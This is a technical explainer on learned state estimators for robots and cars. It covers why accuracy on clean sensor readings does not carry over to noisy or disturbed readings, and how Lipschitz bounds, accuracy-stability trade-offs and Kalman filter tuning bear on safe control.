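# Learned state estimators under sensor noise: why accuracy on clean readings does not carry over, and how the error is bounded for safe control

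## What a learned state estimator computes and what disturbs it

A state estimator is software that computes a machine's state from its sensor readings. The state, written x, is the short list of quantities that describe the machine at one moment and that its controller needs, such as the position and heading of a car. Often no instrument measures these quantities directly. A car that drives by camera, for example, receives an image, and a function has to turn that image into a position before the car can steer. In a learned state estimator, this function is usually a neural network fitted to a large set of readings paired with the true states. It can recover the state almost exactly from readings taken in good conditions and still be far off when noise, rain or a failing component alters the reading, and the machine acts on the estimate in both cases.

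### From state to reading and back

Consider a small car in a corridor, of the sort that Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, simulate. The car carries a LiDAR, a sensor that finds distances with laser pulses, and its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. At some instant the LiDAR sends out 64 rays and returns 64 distances. Those distances form the reading y, which Yang and colleagues describe with the equation

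y = p(x, δ).

The sensor map p represents everything between the state x and the reading, including the shape of the corridor, the optics and the electronics. The disturbance δ covers everything other than the state that changes the reading. A clean reading, p(x, 0), is the one the sensor would give with no disturbance. Usually p has no known formula and δ is unobserved.

The reading then goes into the perception map, a learned function q̂ that turns the 64 distances into a three-number estimate, x̂ = q̂(y). The controller uses x̂ to compute an input, here a velocity. The car moves, and the LiDAR scans again from the new state. An estimation error therefore alters the motion and the next reading, and a run of bad estimates can take the car to places for which the training data held no examples. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) design the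 controller to keep the system near the training data, because their bound on the estimation error holds only there.

### When an exact inverse exists

The perception map q̂ approximates an inverse map q that may not exist. Much of the theory assumes that it does, with q(p(x, 0)) = x for every state x, so that q returns the exact state from any clean reading. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, make this assumption for a sensor without noise and explain that it implies each reading belongs to exactly one state. If engineers knew p, they could treat the reading as the state in other coordinates. They do not know p for a camera, so they fit q̂ to data and accept an error that depends on the state, x̂ = x + e(x).

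Yang and colleagues consider the assumption realistic for positions and orientations, which a single camera image can reveal. The surroundings must still be distinctive enough. In a long uniform corridor with both ends out of range, a LiDAR scan looks the same one metre further on, so no function of the scan can tell the two positions apart. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) allows for such cases by dropping the exact inverse. Two states may produce the same perceived state, and the estimator returns a set of possible states. *Perception-Based Sampled-Data Optimization of Dynamical Systems* (Cothren, Bianchin and colleagues, 2022) uses a milder version of the assumption, in which an inverse recovers the state up to a bounded error.

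Velocity is the standard case in which the assumption fails, because a single sharp image does not determine it. With a short exposure, a camera on a car parked beside a sign and a camera on a car driving past the sign can take the same photograph. With a longer exposure, the camera's motion blurs the image. In *Image as an IMU* (Chen, 2025), a network uses the blur in a single image to predict how the points in it moved and how far away they are, and a least-squares calculation then gives the camera's velocity.

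For ordinary images, the assumption is weakened to q(p(x, 0)) = Cx, where the matrix C picks out the part of the state that the perception map has to recover. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) uses a car whose state contains position, heading and speed. The network estimates the position and heading, and an observer estimates the speed.

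An observer keeps a running estimate of the whole state, including speed. It updates that estimate with a model of the car's motion, compares the predicted position and heading with the network's latest output, and uses the difference to correct the whole estimate. If the network keeps placing the car further along than predicted, the estimated speed is too low and the correction raises it. The method requires detectability, meaning that any two motions that keep producing identical readings must converge to each other. Sensor noise, the network's learning error and errors in the motion model all affect the observer of Chou and colleagues.

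### Why engineers learn the inverse

Classical observers instead use a model of the sensor to predict the reading from the estimated state, then correct the estimate using the difference between the predicted and actual readings. Chou and colleagues give two reasons why this is unattractive with a camera. First, an image of N by N pixels with colour and depth contains 4N² numbers, so even at 100 by 100 pixels a learned sensor model would have to accurately predict 40,000 numbers, while the inverse has to predict three. Second, the sensor model would put the derivatives of a deep network into the equations from which they design the observer, making those equations much harder to solve. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that learning p is much harder than learning its inverse when the reading has far more dimensions than the state.

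The drawback of this choice is that someone who has only q̂ cannot calculate how a given disturbance changes the reading, and through it the estimate, as they could with a good model of p. They have to find out by experiment, using disturbed readings whose true states are known.

### Clean error and noisy error

For a state x, the clean error is the distance between estimate and truth when the reading is clean, and the noisy error is the same distance when it is disturbed:

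clean error = ‖q̂(p(x, 0)) − x‖

noisy error = ‖q̂(p(x, δ)) − x‖

The clean error is one number for each state, but the noisy error changes from reading to reading even while the car stands still. Because the noisy error has a distribution, Yang and colleagues bound it with conformal prediction, which takes a quantile of errors measured beforehand.

Yang and colleagues trace the noisy error to two sources. The perception map may be imperfect, so that q̂(p(x, 0)) differs from x even without a disturbance, and the sensor may deliver a disturbed reading. They note that even when q̂(p(x, 0)) is close to x, q̂(p(x, δ)) need not be, so a small clean error does not imply a small noisy error.

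Some earlier work set this difficulty aside by treating the sensor as deterministic. The 2019 paper by Dean and colleagues does so in its main text, but it argues in a footnote that many of its results extend to any noise to which the perception map has a "bounded response", and notes that many vision algorithms tolerate random pixel noise or small blocked patches. This is a fair point and is consistent with the remark, which allows for estimators that cope well. But whether the response is bounded depends on how q̂ behaves on disturbed readings, and a test on clean readings gives no evidence about that.

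### How disturbances enter the reading

The textbook disturbance is zero-mean Gaussian noise, which pushes a value up as often as down and largely cancels when one averages many readings. Range finders show how much this leaves out. The beam model taught in the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 05* describes each ray with a mixture of four distributions:

- a Gaussian around the true distance, for ordinary measurement noise;
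- an exponential distribution over distances shorter than the true one, for unexpected objects such as a person walking past;
- a spike at the sensor's maximum range, for obstacles that the sensor failed to detect because they absorb light or stand in bright sun;
- a uniform distribution, for readings with no explanation.

A passer-by can only shorten a ray, so this error is one-sided and averaging does not remove it. Yang and colleagues use one-sided noise in the opposite direction, adding an exponentially distributed length to every ray, which makes all surfaces seem further away than they are. This noise is large for a corridor 1.5 m wide, since their parameter of 2/3 means an average addition of 1.5 m if it is a rate and 0.67 m if it is a scale.

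When an obstacle is reported at maximum range, its true distance is lost, but the reading still contains a number, which the network processes like any other distance. Dead camera pixels and a LiDAR that has lost part of its field of view are also cases of lost data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues such faults for cameras, LiDAR and radar, and supplies 94 software routines that inject them into recorded data. It sorts faults by origin (hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these), which is useful for repairing the sensor, but the pattern left in the reading matters more for the estimator. For example, fog, snow and glare alter large parts of an image or scan together, whereas Gaussian pixel noise alters each value independently. The pattern also differs by sensor. Poor light barely affects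 radar, and bad weather affects it less than it affects cameras and LiDAR.

Many disturbances persist from one frame to the next. A raindrop stays on the lens, and heat can slowly shift a sensor's calibration. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues therefore includes bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames. Persistence matters most to observers because they combine successive readings, which helps when the errors are independent but does very little when the same error is present in every frame.

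The size of the error can also depend on the state. A camera that judges distance by the apparent size of a sign will be less accurate from far away, where the sign covers only a few pixels. Yang and colleagues allow for this by letting the disturbance distribution vary with x. Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, argue that fixed zero-mean Gaussian noise misdescribes learned vision sensors for this reason. Their model multiplies the undisturbed measurement by a random factor and then adds ordinary noise, so the error grows with the size of the measurement. Sun and colleagues warn that a perception module's output can be "wildly biased" in ways that depend on the state.

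Deliberate tampering differs from these other disturbances because an attacker chooses δ, possibly with knowledge of q̂, and will look for the value that does the most damage. A distribution measured in advance is little help in predicting that choice. The alternative, used in the 2019 paper by Dean and colleagues, is to assume nothing about probabilities and plan for the worst disturbance within a stated limit. This also covers an attacker who cannot exceed the limit.

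### Sensor noise and unfamiliar inputs

An estimate can also be wrong without any disturbance, because the network was never trained on anything like the reading. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness inherent in the sensor, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the model's lack of knowledge about inputs unlike its training data. More varied training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not the sensor's randomness.

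Their simulations isolate the second kind because they add no random noise to the sensor readings. They trained a network on LiDAR scans of round obstacles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m. Using a controller that treated the network's estimates as exact, the car hit none of these obstacles in 1,000 runs. When they substituted squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2.0 m, the car crashed in 18% of runs. So even without noise, a small error measured in one kind of scene may not carry over to another.

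In a second experiment, with a four-legged robot and a camera, collisions rose from 2% to 97% of 100 trials when the scene became pale and low in contrast, as in dense fog, and a cube replaced the sphere used in training. Since both changes came at once, the fog's contribution to the increase is unknown. The two kinds of uncertainty also overlap in practice. Fog, for example, removes contrast from the image and makes it differ from the clear-air images used in training. Adding foggy images to the training data would help with that difference, but the detail hidden by fog would still be missing from the reading.

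### What the controller does with a wrong estimate

*Estimation-Aware Control on Quadrotor State Manifolds via Anisotropic Covariance Filtering* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the controller treats each estimate as the true state. When a sensor briefly fails and the estimate drifts, the controller reacts as if the machine itself had moved.

Suppose a car is 0.1 m from a wall, the estimator puts the distance at 0.4 m, and the controller limits the approach speed, in metres per second, to the remaining distance in metres. (Control barrier functions, which restrict a controller's inputs so that the machine stays safe, can produce rules of this kind.) With the true distance, the limit would start at 0.1 m/s and shrink as the car approached, so the car would never touch the wall. With the estimate, the limit starts at 0.4 m/s. If the 0.3 m error persists and the car drives at the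 limit, it hits the wall after about 0.3 seconds, still moving at 0.3 m/s. The estimation error causes the collision even though the rule is sound and the controller follows it exactly. If there were only one wall, an error in the other direction would just slow the car down, but in a corridor, a 0.3 m error to either side leaves one of the two walls closer than the controller assumes.

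## Why exact recovery from clean readings leaves the noisy error open

A perception map that makes no error on clean readings can still make errors on noisy ones. Part of that error comes from the choice of map and the rest from the sensor, and better training can remove only the first part. Small calculations with one or two readings show both parts. They also help clarify a dispute among image reconstruction researchers, ongoing since 2019, over whether learned methods are inherently unstable.

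### Clean readings do not fix the map

Suppose a car drives along a corridor 1.5 m wide, and a sensor measures its distances r1 and r2 to the left and right walls. The controller needs the distance to the left wall. The obvious estimate is r1 itself. But if the car counts as a point, the clean ranges always add up to 1.5 m, so one can add any multiple of r1 + r2 − 1.5 without changing the result:

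x̂ = r1 + k(r1 + r2 − 1.5)

The clean error is zero at every position for every value of k, so a test on clean readings, however long, cannot show which values of k keep the error small under noise.

If the two ranges contain errors n1 and n2, the estimate is wrong by (1 + k)n1 + k·n2. If these errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √((1 + k)² + k²) m. If both ranges also have a mean error μ, the estimate has a bias of (1 + 2k)μ.

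| k | Clean error | Typical error with 0.05 m of noise | Bias from a mean error μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.035 m | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 m | μ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.11 m | 3μ |
| 10 | 0 | 0.74 m | 21μ |

With k = −0.5, the estimate is the average of two measurements of the same position, r1 and 1.5 − r2. Independent errors partly cancel in the average, and an error common to both ranges cancels completely. With k = 10, the estimate magnifies the mismatch between the ranges, which is zero on clean readings and otherwise entirely noise. The one-sided noise that Yang and colleagues simulated lengthens every ray by at least 0.67 m on average, which would bias this estimate by at least 14 m. The best k depends on the noise. If only the left range is unreliable, k = −1 is ideal because the estimate is then 1.5 − r2.

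Training on clean readings does not determine k either. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the training data. Here that error is zero for every k, so the final k depends on the starting weights. If a linear model w1·r1 + w2·r2 + b starts with all three weights at zero, gradient descent ends at k ≈ −0.24, where the typical error is only 0.04 m. Large random starting weights could lead to a much worse k, still with zero error on clean data.

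Clean data from a real LiDAR leave far more of the network's behavior undetermined. For a car with three state variables and 64 rays, the clean scans form a three-dimensional surface in a 64-dimensional space. From each clean scan, 61 independent directions lead off the surface, and clean data contain no information about how the network responds along them. When noise affects each ray independently, these directions account for 61/64, or about 95%, of the noise's average squared size.

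In *Learning Generalizable Neural Operators for Inverse Problems*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind on physics problems. They trained several models on noise-free data to infer a cause from its effect, such as the permeability of a porous material from the pressure inside it, or the forces on an elastic plate from its deformation. They then added Gaussian noise to the test measurements. A plain neural network was among the most accurate models on clean data, but its error rose sharply with the noise. Thorpe and colleagues suspect that it relied on fine-grained correlations in the measurements. A simple example of such a correlation is r1 + r2 = 1.5.

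Some models that output a probability distribution over possible answers kept a nearly constant error as the noise grew, but they were less accurate without noise. In the porous-material problem, a simulation based on the plain network's answers reproduced the clean measurements to within about 6%, compared with 16% for one of the steadiest probabilistic models.

### How far a disturbance can move the estimate

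The Lipschitz constant L of a perception map is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in the reading. It gives a ceiling on the noisy error in two steps:

‖q̂(p(x, δ)) − x‖ ≤ ‖q̂(p(x, δ)) − q̂(p(x, 0))‖ + ‖q̂(p(x, 0)) − x‖

noisy error ≤ L × ‖p(x, δ) − p(x, 0)‖ + clean error

The first line is the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from the noisy estimate to the truth is at most the distance from the noisy estimate to the clean one plus the distance from the clean estimate to the truth. The second line replaces the distance between the two estimates with the largest value that L allows. *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question* (Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, 2022) proves this inequality for linear sensors with added noise. It uses a local version of L that considers only disturbances up to a chosen size, which is useful because a network's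 estimate may change slowly near clean readings and rapidly elsewhere.

In the corridor, L equals √((1 + k)² + k²), which is 0.71 for k = −0.5 and 14.9 for k = 10. If both ranges are 0.05 m too long, the reading as a whole changes by 0.071 m, and the upper bound on the error is L times that change. For k = 10, the bound and the actual error are both 1.05 m. For k = −0.5, the bound is 0.05 m, but the actual error is zero because the two range errors cancel.

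The worst-case error is usually far larger than the error that random noise causes. Suppose an estimate of one coordinate has slope L, and each of D readings has independent noise of size σ. The typical error is then about Lσ. But the noise vector has a length of about σ√D, and the worst disturbance of that length causes an error of Lσ√D, which is √D times larger. That factor is 8 for a scan of 64 rays and 200 for an image containing 40,000 numbers. A network with a large slope can therefore perform acceptably under random noise and still fail badly when an attacker chooses the disturbance.

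A small L is not enough when the disturbance is large. If the LiDAR loses the ray to the left wall and reports a maximum range of 10 m, r1 is wrong by at least 8.5 m, and even the estimate with k = −0.5 is off by at least 4.25 m. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) derives limiting the slope during training as a defence against the worst noise distribution within a set range. This mainly helps against small and moderate disturbances.

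### When accuracy requires a steep map

For some sensors, an accurate map cannot have a small slope. Suppose two states 1 m apart give clean readings 0.02 apart, and a perception map has a clean error of at most 0.05 m at both. Its two outputs must be at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9 m apart, so its slope between the two readings is at least 0.9/0.02 = 45.

At long range, a stereo camera gives nearly the same reading for objects a metre apart in depth. It finds depth from disparity, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the left and right images. If depth in metres is 50 divided by disparity, an object at 50 m has a disparity of 1.00 pixels and an object at 51 m has a disparity of 0.98. A disturbance of about 0.02 pixels can therefore turn the first reading into the second. An estimator that is accurate to 0.05 m on clean readings will then return a depth close to 51 m for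 the object at 50 m, an error of at least 0.95 m.

More generally, if two states lie a distance s apart, their readings lie a distance g apart, and the clean error is at most c, then

L ≥ (s − 2c)/g.

Capping the slope also limits accuracy on clean readings. With a cap of 10 in the example above, the map's two outputs can differ by at most 0.2 m, so its error on clean readings must be at least 0.4 m at one of the two states.

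Evangelista and colleagues prove a corresponding trade-off for linear sensors that deliver at least as many readings as unknowns. Their stability constant measures how much error the noise adds beyond the largest clean error, per unit of noise, and an estimator counts as stable if the constant is below 1. With the numbers above, their theorem also gives a minimum of 45. They give two extreme examples. An estimator that ignores the reading and always returns the average state is perfectly stable but almost useless. The exact inverse of the sensor has no clean error but is extremely unstable if the sensor barely responds to some change in the state.

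The theorem sets only a lower limit on instability, and many estimators are far above that limit, so an estimator can sometimes be made more stable without becoming less accurate. Evangelista and colleagues conclude from the theorem that this is impossible, which is too strong as a general statement. In the corridor, changing k from 10 to −0.5 divides the slope by 21 and does not reduce clean accuracy. The smallest slope that any exact map can have there is 1/√2, or 0.71, and k = −0.5 attains it. The corridor sensor is good, so a bad noisy error there comes from the map. With the stereo camera at 50 m, every accurate map has a large slope, so reducing the error requires a better sensor, a second viewpoint or a combination of many readings.

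### How zero-mean noise causes bias

Noise that averages to zero in the reading may not average to zero in the estimate, which complicates combining many readings. An object 10 m from the stereo camera has a disparity of 5 pixels. If the measured disparity is one pixel too small, the formula gives 12.5 m, an error of +2.5 m. If it is one pixel too large, the formula gives 8.3 m, an error of −1.7 m. If both are equally likely, the average estimate is about 10.4 m.

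The bias comes from the curvature of the map. For a smooth function f and zero-mean noise of standard deviation σ, the estimates have a spread of approximately |f′(y)|σ and a bias of approximately ½f″(y)σ². At a disparity of 5 pixels, the function 50/y has a slope of −2 and a second derivative of 0.8, so one pixel of noise gives a spread of about 2 m and a bias of about 0.4 m. The bias grows with the cube of the depth and would be about 3.2 m at 20 m by the same formula. The approximation fails once noise can bring the disparity close to zero, because the computed depth then grows without limit. A linear map has no curvature, so zero-mean noise causes no bias in the corridor, whatever the value of k.

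A bias of 0.4 m matters little in a single estimate with a spread of 2 m, but it matters much more to an observer, which combines successive estimates. Averaging 100 independent depth estimates reduces their spread to about 0.2 m but leaves the bias at 0.4 m. Averaging the 100 disparities first and then converting the result to depth reduces the disparity noise to 0.1 pixels and the bias to about 4 mm. A learned perception map that passes its output to an observer converts each reading before any averaging, as in the first case. The bias also makes obstacles seem further away than they are, which is a problem for collision avoidance.

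### Error that no estimator can avoid

In the corridor, k = −0.5 gives the smallest typical error of the whole family, 0.035 m. If the noise is Gaussian, no unbiased estimator, whether a formula or a neural network, can do better with those two readings, because the noise has removed information that the estimator cannot recover. More rays would lower this minimum error, but not to zero.

A biased estimator can get below the floor on average. Suppose the noise is 0.5 m on each range, and the car is equally likely to be anywhere across the corridor. The estimate with k = −0.5 then has a typical error of 0.35 m. Moving every estimate 40% of the way towards the middle of the corridor reduces the typical error on noisy readings to 0.27 m, but introduces an error of up to 0.3 m on clean ones. So under heavy noise, exact recovery from clean readings may not be desirable.

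However, a lower average error does not make this estimator safer. When the car is 0.1 m from the left wall, the estimator puts it at 0.36 m on average, nearly the same error that led to the collision in the earlier braking example. Training on noisy data to minimise average squared error favours this compromise because it rewards accuracy at typical positions.

The floor can also be derived without probabilities. If a disparity reading of 5 pixels may be wrong by up to one pixel, the object could be at any depth between 8.3 m and 12.5 m. Any depth the estimator returns is at least 2.1 m from one end of that range. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) uses the term feasible set for all the states that could have produced a given reading. Its theory covers nonlinear sensors with bounded additive noise, and it provides algorithms that estimate the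 width of the feasible set for an individual reading. For a whole dataset, *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) defines an average distance between states that share a reading, and proves that the lowest average error any estimator can achieve lies between half that distance and the full distance.

These limits depend on the sensor and the range of possible states, so engineers can in principle calculate them before training. However, the algorithms of Iagaru and colleagues need a model of the sensor, which engineers training a perception map for a camera usually lack. They can still search their data for pairs of similar readings from distant states, but finding none proves little if the data are sparse.

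### The dispute over learned image reconstruction

Similar but harder problems appeared earlier in medical imaging. To save time, an MRI scanner measures the strengths of only some of the wave patterns that add up to an image. A CT scanner takes X-ray projections from a limited number of directions. In both cases, a network can learn to turn incomplete measurements into a full image.

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tested six such networks. For each network, an algorithm searched for a small change that would alter the output as much as possible. It usually changed the image, but in one case it changed the measurements directly. Barely visible or invisible changes produced severe artefacts in three of the MRI networks and clear artefacts in a CT network. The same changes hardly affected a classical method.

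Antun and colleagues also tested the networks on images with small added details. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses completely lost added letters and card symbols, whereas one of the MRI networks reproduced such details well despite never having seen them in training. The same MRI network was highly unstable under tiny worst-case changes, so success in one test did not predict success in the other. Three networks produced worse images when they received more measurements than in training. Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods" for these problems.

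In January 2020, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation in *The troublesome kernel*. They showed that if a method accurately recovers two very different images whose measurements are nearly identical, its output must change steeply between those measurements. The argument is the same as for the stereo camera, and it applies to any reconstruction method, learned or not. The title refers to the sensor's kernel, the set of changes to an image that leave its measurements unchanged. Gottschling and colleagues also argue that random noise, not only deliberate attacks, can trigger these failures. The first version was subtitled "why deep learning for inverse problems is typically unstable", but the journal version's subtitle refers instead to a trade-off between accuracy and stability, which describes the theorem better.

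Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a much more favourable view. They trained more than 25 networks on tasks ranging from artificial one-dimensional signals to MRI scans of knees, adding fresh Gaussian noise of varying strength to the measurements during training. They then tested the networks on random noise and on worst-case noise of a fixed size. They compared the networks with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that favours images with few jumps between neighbouring pixels. Unlike Antun and colleagues, they also computed worst-case noise specifically for the classical method.

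In every task, Genzel and colleagues found networks that resisted worst-case noise at least as well as the benchmark and did better under moderate and strong random noise. Some artefacts were features that the disturbance had placed in the data, so a faithful reconstruction would contain them. The classical method produced the same false ellipses when the researchers gave it the worst-case measurements computed for a network.

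Differences in training noise may explain part of the disagreement. Genzel and colleagues trained one of their networks with and without noise. The error of the version trained without noise rose sharply once worst-case noise reached about 15% of the signal. They call training on noiseless data an "inverse crime" and suggest that the networks in the 2019 tests had this defect. That cannot be the full explanation, because AUTOMAP, one of the unstable networks in those tests, was trained with white noise added to its measurements. The strength of the added noise, the design of the network and the sensor presumably also matter.

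The two sides largely agree about the sensor's role. When Genzel and colleagues switched to a different pattern of MRI measurements, both the network and the classical method became more vulnerable, which they attribute to the kernel. Their results are also compatible with the trade-off. On the one-dimensional signals, the classical method recovered the clean signal exactly and the networks did not, but the networks performed better under noise overall. A theorem about methods that are almost exact on nearly indistinguishable images does not imply that a network is unstable if it gives up some of that accuracy.

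More recent work has not settled the dispute. *LAMA-Net* (2025) describes a network that learned from clean data and remained stable in tests modelled on those of Antun and colleagues, so clean training does not always produce an unstable map. But in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), Buğday, Saeys and Peck computed tiny changes to the scanner data that made a false white line appear in the images reconstructed by existing MRI networks. On brain scans, changing the input images by about 1% changed one network's reconstructions by an average of 76% and another's by 10%.

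Buğday and colleagues note that their results contradict those of Genzel and colleagues and that the field has not reached a consensus. They also infer that such false details can easily arise from noise alone. Their experiment does not establish this, because an optimisation algorithm chose the disturbances. Although these disturbances look like random noise, actual random noise in so many dimensions is very unlikely to point in a particular harmful direction.

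### From images to a three-number state

Most of these imaging problems have fewer measurements than unknowns. In one task of Genzel and colleagues, the network had to recover 784 pixel values from 300 measurements, so many different images fit the same data even without noise. The corridor car has 64 range readings and three unknowns, so its sensor has no such built-in ambiguity. Distant states give similar readings only where the surroundings repeat themselves or the sensor responds weakly, as a stereo camera does at long range. The pessimistic theorems therefore apply to state estimation only in those places. The analysis of Evangelista and colleagues is closest to the car's case because it assumes at least as many readings as unknowns, but it covers only linear sensors.

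The surplus of readings also has a drawback, because it creates the many directions along which clean data do not determine the network's response. Errors are also harder to notice, because a wrong position in the corridor looks like any other position, whereas a radiologist may recognise some artefacts as physically impossible. Without a good model of the camera, there is often no classical method to compare against.

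But the surplus can also suppress noise when it is used well. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (Lerma Pineda and Petersen, 2022) considers d unknowns and D readings, where the clean readings lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface and the inverse is well behaved on that surface. It proves that a network exists which approximates the inverse and passes on only about d/D of the average squared size of small Gaussian noise, up to a constant that depends on how steep the inverse is. Roughly, the network first projects each noisy reading back towards the surface, which discards the noise in all other directions. For three unknowns and 64 rays, d/D is about 5%. The corridor estimate with k = −0.5 does the same with one unknown and two readings, where the factor is one half.

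Lerma Pineda and Petersen also show that training on randomly perturbed readings can find such a network, and their numerical experiments support this for several physics problems. Their guarantee requires Gaussian noise weak enough to keep the reading near the surface. It does not cover errors that all the rays share. In the corridor, such an error cancelled only because the two walls face each other. If all 64 rays hit the same wall and each came back 0.2 m too long, their average would also be 0.2 m too long.

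## Why an estimator fitted to one noise distribution can fail under another

Training on readings with random noise rules out many estimators that fit clean readings, because an estimator that magnifies the noise now has a large training error. But training then selects the best estimator for that particular noise distribution, which can perform poorly under another.

### The best estimate depends on the noise

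Suppose that training minimises the mean squared error, and consider all the occasions on which the sensor returns one particular reading y. The true state differs between them, because many combinations of state and disturbance produce the same reading, but the estimator has to return the same number a every time. Its mean squared error over these occasions is

E[(x − a)² | y] = Var(x | y) + (E[x | y] − a)².

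The first term is the spread of the states behind the reading, which no choice of a can change. The second term vanishes when a equals E[x | y], the average state given the reading, so that average is the best estimate. Bayes' rule gives its value:

E[x | y] = ∫ x f(y | x) f(x) dx ÷ ∫ f(y | x) f(x) dx.

Here f(x) describes how often each state occurs, and f(y | x) describes how likely state x is to produce the reading y. For a given sensor map, the disturbance distribution alone determines f(y | x). If rain changes that distribution, the best estimate for the same reading changes too. Minimising the absolute error would give the median state rather than the average, but the median also depends on that distribution.

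A case with a single number shows the size of the effect. Let the state have mean zero and variance 1, let the reading be the state plus independent zero-mean noise of variance σ², and let the estimate be the reading times a gain g. The mean squared error is then

(1 − g)² + g²σ².

The first term comes from shrinking the reading and the second from the noise that remains. Their sum is smallest at g = 1/(1 + σ²), and if the state and noise are both Gaussian, no other estimator does better. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (Akram and Vikalo, 2024) gives the version for many readings of one unchanging state. The best estimator in that case is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large values, where the penalty is the noise variance divided by the state variance.

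For noise of variance 1, the best gain is 0.5. Without noise, that gain has a mean squared error of 0.25, while a gain of 1 has no error. A gain of 0.5 is better than a gain of 1 when the noise variance exceeds 1/3. Above a noise variance of 3, however, its error exceeds 1, which is the error of an estimator that ignores the sensor and always returns zero.

The best estimate depends on the shape of the noise distribution as well as its variance. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.1 with probability 0.9, and Gaussian with variance 9.1 with probability 0.1, so the overall variance is again 1. The best estimate for a reading of 1 is now 0.87 instead of 0.5, because the noise was probably small. For a reading of 6 it is 0.59 instead of 3, because the reading is almost certainly an outlier. An estimator fitted to Gaussian noise of variance 1 halves every reading, so it gives this outlier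 about five times too much weight.

### Two range sensors that swap noise levels

In these examples the best estimator for noisy readings has some clean error. The corridor car shows that a change of noise can do just as much damage to an estimator with none. Its estimate of the distance to the left wall, r1 + k(r1 + r2 − 1.5), is exact on clean readings for every k. If the errors of the two ranges are independent, with mean zero and standard deviations σ1 and σ2, the estimate has an error variance of (1 + k)²σ1² + k²σ2². This is smallest at

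k = −σ1²/(σ1² + σ2²).

If the left range has noise of 0.02 m and the right range 0.10 m, the best k is −0.038, which puts 96% of the weight on the left range and 4% on the right. The typical error is then about 0.020 m. If the sun moves and the two sensors swap noise levels, the same estimator has a typical error of about 0.096 m, nearly five times as large, while a refitted one would still have an error of 0.020 m. The plain average, k = −0.5, has an error of 0.051 m before and after the swap. It is not the best choice in either case, but using it doesn't require knowing which sensor is noisier.

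The obvious check on the sensors, computing the mismatch r1 + r2 − 1.5, would not reveal this change. The mismatch equals the sum of the two errors, so its standard deviation is 0.102 m before and after the swap. Tracking the ranges over time could still reveal the change, since the noisier range changes faster than the car can move.

### A trade-off for filters with a fixed gain

Observers face the same problem, because they have to weigh each new measurement against a prediction. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, analyse it for a vehicle whose perception map extracts a position from camera images. They model the motion and the perception map's output z with linear equations:

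x(t+1) = A x(t) + w(t)

z(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

The term w stands for random influences on the motion. The term v is the error of the perception map, and engineers estimate its covariance R from data. A linear filter then updates its estimate with

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + K [z(t+1) − C A x̂(t)].

The bracket contains the innovation, the difference between the new measurement and the predicted one. The gain K determines how far the innovation moves the estimate, and it is constant in this analysis.

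For such a filter, the error P(K) is the long-run mean squared error under the training noise, summed over the components of the state. The sensitivity S(K) is how much P(K) rises for each unit of variance added to every measurement. The Kalman filter, the standard method for this problem, uses the K that minimises P(K).

Al Makdah and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable sensitivity strictly decreases as the permitted error rises from the Kalman filter's error to that of a filter that ignores the sensor. Among the filters with the lowest sensitivity for their error, the Kalman filter is therefore both the most accurate and the most sensitive. Accuracy here means a small error under the training noise, not on clean readings, so this trade-off differs from the earlier one, in which an exact map had to be steep because the sensor responded weakly.

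With a one-number state, the formulas are short. Take x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w, measured directly, with a variance of 0.1 for w and a noise variance of R. Then

P(K) = [0.1(1 − K)² + RK²] / [1 − 0.81(1 − K)²]

S(K) = K² / [1 − 0.81(1 − K)²].

| Gain K | Error at R = 0.1 | Error at R = 2.5 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 2.04 | 0.82 |
| 0.597 (Kalman gain for R = 0.1) | 0.060 | 1.05 | 0.41 |
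| 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.341 | 0.083 |
| 0.122 (Kalman gain for R = 2.5) | 0.210 | 0.304 | 0.039 |
| 0 (ignores the sensor) | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0 |

When the noise variance rises from 0.1 to 2.5, the error of the filter tuned to the lower value, which has a gain of 0.597, grows from 0.060 to 1.05, twice the error of a filter that uses no sensor. A filter with a gain of 0.2 has more than double the tuned filter's error at a variance of 0.1, but a smaller error once the variance exceeds about 0.35. A filter with a gain of 0.9 has a larger error than the tuned filter at every noise variance in the table, so a less accurate filter is not necessarily more robust. The theorem only compares filters that are already the least sensitive for their level of accuracy.

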